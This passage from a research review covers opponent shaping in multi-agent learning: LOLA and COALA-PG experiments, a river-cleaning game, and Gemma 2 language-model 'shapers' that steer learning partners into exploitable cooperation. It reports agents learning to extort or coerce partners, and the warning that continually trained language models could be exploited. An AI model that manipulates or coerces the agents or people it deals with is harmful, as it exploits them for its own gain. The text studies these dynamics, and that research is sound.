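The pattern held when the agents had to learn from samples of play. Each episode lasted 10 rounds, and the partner could update over 20 episodes. Three quarters of each agent's partners were independent learners, and the agents had to play without being told which kind they faced. Agents trained with COALA-PG led independent learners to cooperate in the early episodes and exploited them towards the end, while cooperating with one another. With the M-FOS update, the whole group ended up defecting. COALA-PG agents also failed to cooperate with each other when the group had no independent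 learners.

### Why LOLA works best with a short forecast

LOLA agents cooperate with each other even though neither is an independent learner. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to how LOLA models the other agent. Each agent starts from the other's current policy, simulates one or more independent updates to it, and improves its own return against the result. The simulated partner is therefore an independent learner that starts with a LOLA agent's policy.

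After one or two simulated updates, the imagined partner still resembles the real one. If the real partner is an extortioner, the agent gets both gradients that a mixed group provides, so it learns how to influence a learner and also learns to cooperate with an extortioner. After many simulated updates, the imagined partner has already given in, so the agent learns only how to treat a partner who gives in.

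Experiments with exact derivatives confirmed this. Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when trained with few look-ahead steps but earned low rewards when trained with many. To find out why, Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy that had been trained with 20 steps and let a new independent learner train against it. The policy extorted the learner. The LOLA agents had therefore done badly together because each was trying to extort the other, not because they had simply learned to defect.

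Adding the ordinary gradient against the real partner raised the agents' rewards. With a 20-step forecast, the researchers gave this gradient a weight of 0.6 and LOLA's own gradient 0.4. A longer forecast captures more of the agent's influence but can lead to worse results if the agent stops accounting for a partner that is also making threats.

### Cleaning a river

Meulemans and colleagues also tested the method in a game where cooperating takes many moves. Two players share a small grid with a polluted river and an orchard, and each scores a point for every apple they pick. Apples grow faster when the river is cleaner, and none grow while the river has three or more patches of dirt. Cleaning takes time that a player could spend picking apples, so each would prefer the other to do it. A player can also zap the other from up to two cells away, which succeeds nine times in ten and freezes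 the victim for five steps.

Agents trained with COALA-PG against independent learners earned more than agents trained with the other methods. Their partners did more of the cleaning and zapped less often, but also earned more than they did with the other agents. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and zapped less than when they trained with independent learners alone.

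Zapping is the closest thing to punishment in this game. Its decline could equally mean that the threat of zapping works and so rarely has to be carried out, or that the agents stopped zapping because it wasted time. One could distinguish these explanations by forcing one player to stop cleaning and seeing whether the other zaps it, much as Calvano and colleagues forced firms to cut their prices.

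### Language models as shapers and partners

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried a similar arrangement with language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and each chose an action by producing a single token. In the baseline, both were independent learners that updated after every episode of 20 rounds. In the main experiments, one player was a "shaper" that updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all five. Its prompt included a running count of the outcomes so far.

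The researchers used five games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In this version of Chicken, each player loses 5 in a crash. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer. In the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, the researchers doubled the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, making that the shaper's highest payoff. The last column below gives the average payoff that the partner could have guaranteed itself, whatever the shaper did.

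| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its partner | Partner's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |

The result in Chicken looks like deterrence. The shaper soon stopped swerving, like Schelling's speeding driver, and swerving then became the partner's best reply.

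In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper left its partner worse off than extortion would have. An extorted partner gets at least the mutual defection payoff, which is 1 in this game, and that limits an extortioner to about 3.67. This partner got 0.10 and would have done much better by always defecting. The shaper held its rate of cooperation steady for a while, which kept the partner cooperating, and then slowly lowered it. By the end the partner hardly ever defected, so it had few chances to learn that defecting would earn it more. Matching pennies also shows influence without deterrence, because the partner could have averaged 0 by choosing at random.

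Garcia Segura and colleagues trained more shapers against partners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, these shapers earned average payoffs between 3.95 and 3.99. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper's average fell to 3.50 and the partner's rose to 0.53.

The researchers also checked whether the extra information in the shaper's prompt could explain its success. They gave one of two independent learners a count of outcomes that reset after each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma both still got 1.00, and matching pennies stayed close to even. In Chicken the better-informed player got 2.60 and the other 1.38, but when the researchers changed the other player's action labels, and with them its initial tendencies, the better-informed player got 1.00 and the other 3.00. Information about the current episode is therefore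 not enough to explain the shaper's success. The shaper also remembers earlier episodes and counts rewards across them, and the test doesn't show how much each of these contributes.

The cooperative results depend on how the shaper is rewarded. In the stag hunt, the best outcome for the shaper is also the best for its partner, though nine in ten baseline pairs hunted hare instead. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the designers had to change the shaper's payoffs to get cooperation. When they instead rewarded it with the sum of both players' payoffs, the shaper cooperated and its partner defected in equilibrium.

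### Partners that adapt within an episode

In all these experiments, a partner updates its parameters while the agent's stay fixed. Weis and colleagues showed that an agent can learn to influence a partner without this arrangement. To find out why their independent learners came to cooperate after training with varied partners, they split the process into stages.

The first agent trained only against random memory-one policies. It learned to identify its opponent's policy and switch to the best reply within the episode. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it by exploiting how it adapted. When two such extortioners trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues had found the same steps, but with parameter updates instead of adaptation within an episode.

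Weis and colleagues used two learning methods, neither of which contains a model of how the partner learns. The first, A2C, is a standard policy-gradient method. In the mixed training, its settings credited each action with all later rewards in the episode, at a discount factor of 0.99. If an early defection makes the partner more cooperative thirty rounds later, the benefit therefore counts in favour of that defection. The second method trains a network to predict both players' moves and rewards, simulates the next 15 rounds for each possible action, and favours the action with the better simulated outcome. Its forecasts can include the partner's adaptation because the network has learned to predict it.

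The two methods differed in reliability. Against the frozen agent, the predictive method's extortioner averaged about −1.1 a round in the payoffs used here. A2C's extortioner averaged about −0.75, which is better than the payoff for mutual cooperation. But when two A2C extortioners trained together, some pairs reached cooperation and later collapsed into mutual defection.

Such agents can learn to value the deterrent effect of a punishment, as long as the partner adapts while later rewards are still credited to the punishment. Whether an independent learner can do this depends on which changes in its partner are reflected in the rewards it trains on. Decentralised training does not prevent it, since each of these agents still trained separately on its own reward. The evidence is indirect, however, because the experiments measured rewards and rates of cooperation. A more direct test would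 compare retaliating with forgiving at the same point in a game against the frozen agent.

### Coercion

An agent that gains by changing what its partner learns can be rewarded whether its threats protect a fair arrangement or coerce the partner into an unfair one. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that language models that keep training on their own interactions could be exploited by opponents with no access to the models.

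Two equally matched extortioners do badly together, and further training can lead them to cooperate. This offers little protection to a weaker partner, and agents that have trained only against weak partners may not recognise an equal. Lee and colleagues found that M-FOS and Shaper, which had trained only against independent learners, got the lowest scores of all the methods when they played copies of themselves in Chicken.

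Training can include other kinds of partner. Lee and colleagues trained their update rule against itself in 40% of matches, and in the prisoner's dilemma two copies ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds. But in training matches between copies, they credited each copy with the average of both payoffs. This rewarded fairness between copies directly, so the result doesn't show that selfish agents would arrive at it.

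Against an independent learner, the same rule eventually cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. Given that experiment's payoffs, the learner must have averaged less than 0.65 a round, whereas mutual defection would have given it 1. Lee and colleagues also trained their rule against opponents built to exploit it. In matching pennies, this cut the amount an exploiter could gain from 0.376 to 0.144, so training can make an agent harder to coerce, though the agent may still coerce others.

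People may have trouble resisting extortion. In laboratory experiments described in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs that used either extortionate or generous policies. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

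A partner can also refuse to give in to an extortioner. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. Against an agent that returns 71% of cooperation, a partner who defects loses about 0.43 a round. If the refusal leads the extortioner to return all cooperation, the partner then gains about 0.57 in every later round. This works only if the extortioner is still learning. It also requires the partner to value its own influence, because refusing is a punishment that lowers the partner's own reward now and raises it later only by changing the extortioner's policy. An independent learner accounts for the immediate loss but not the later gain, so it gives in.
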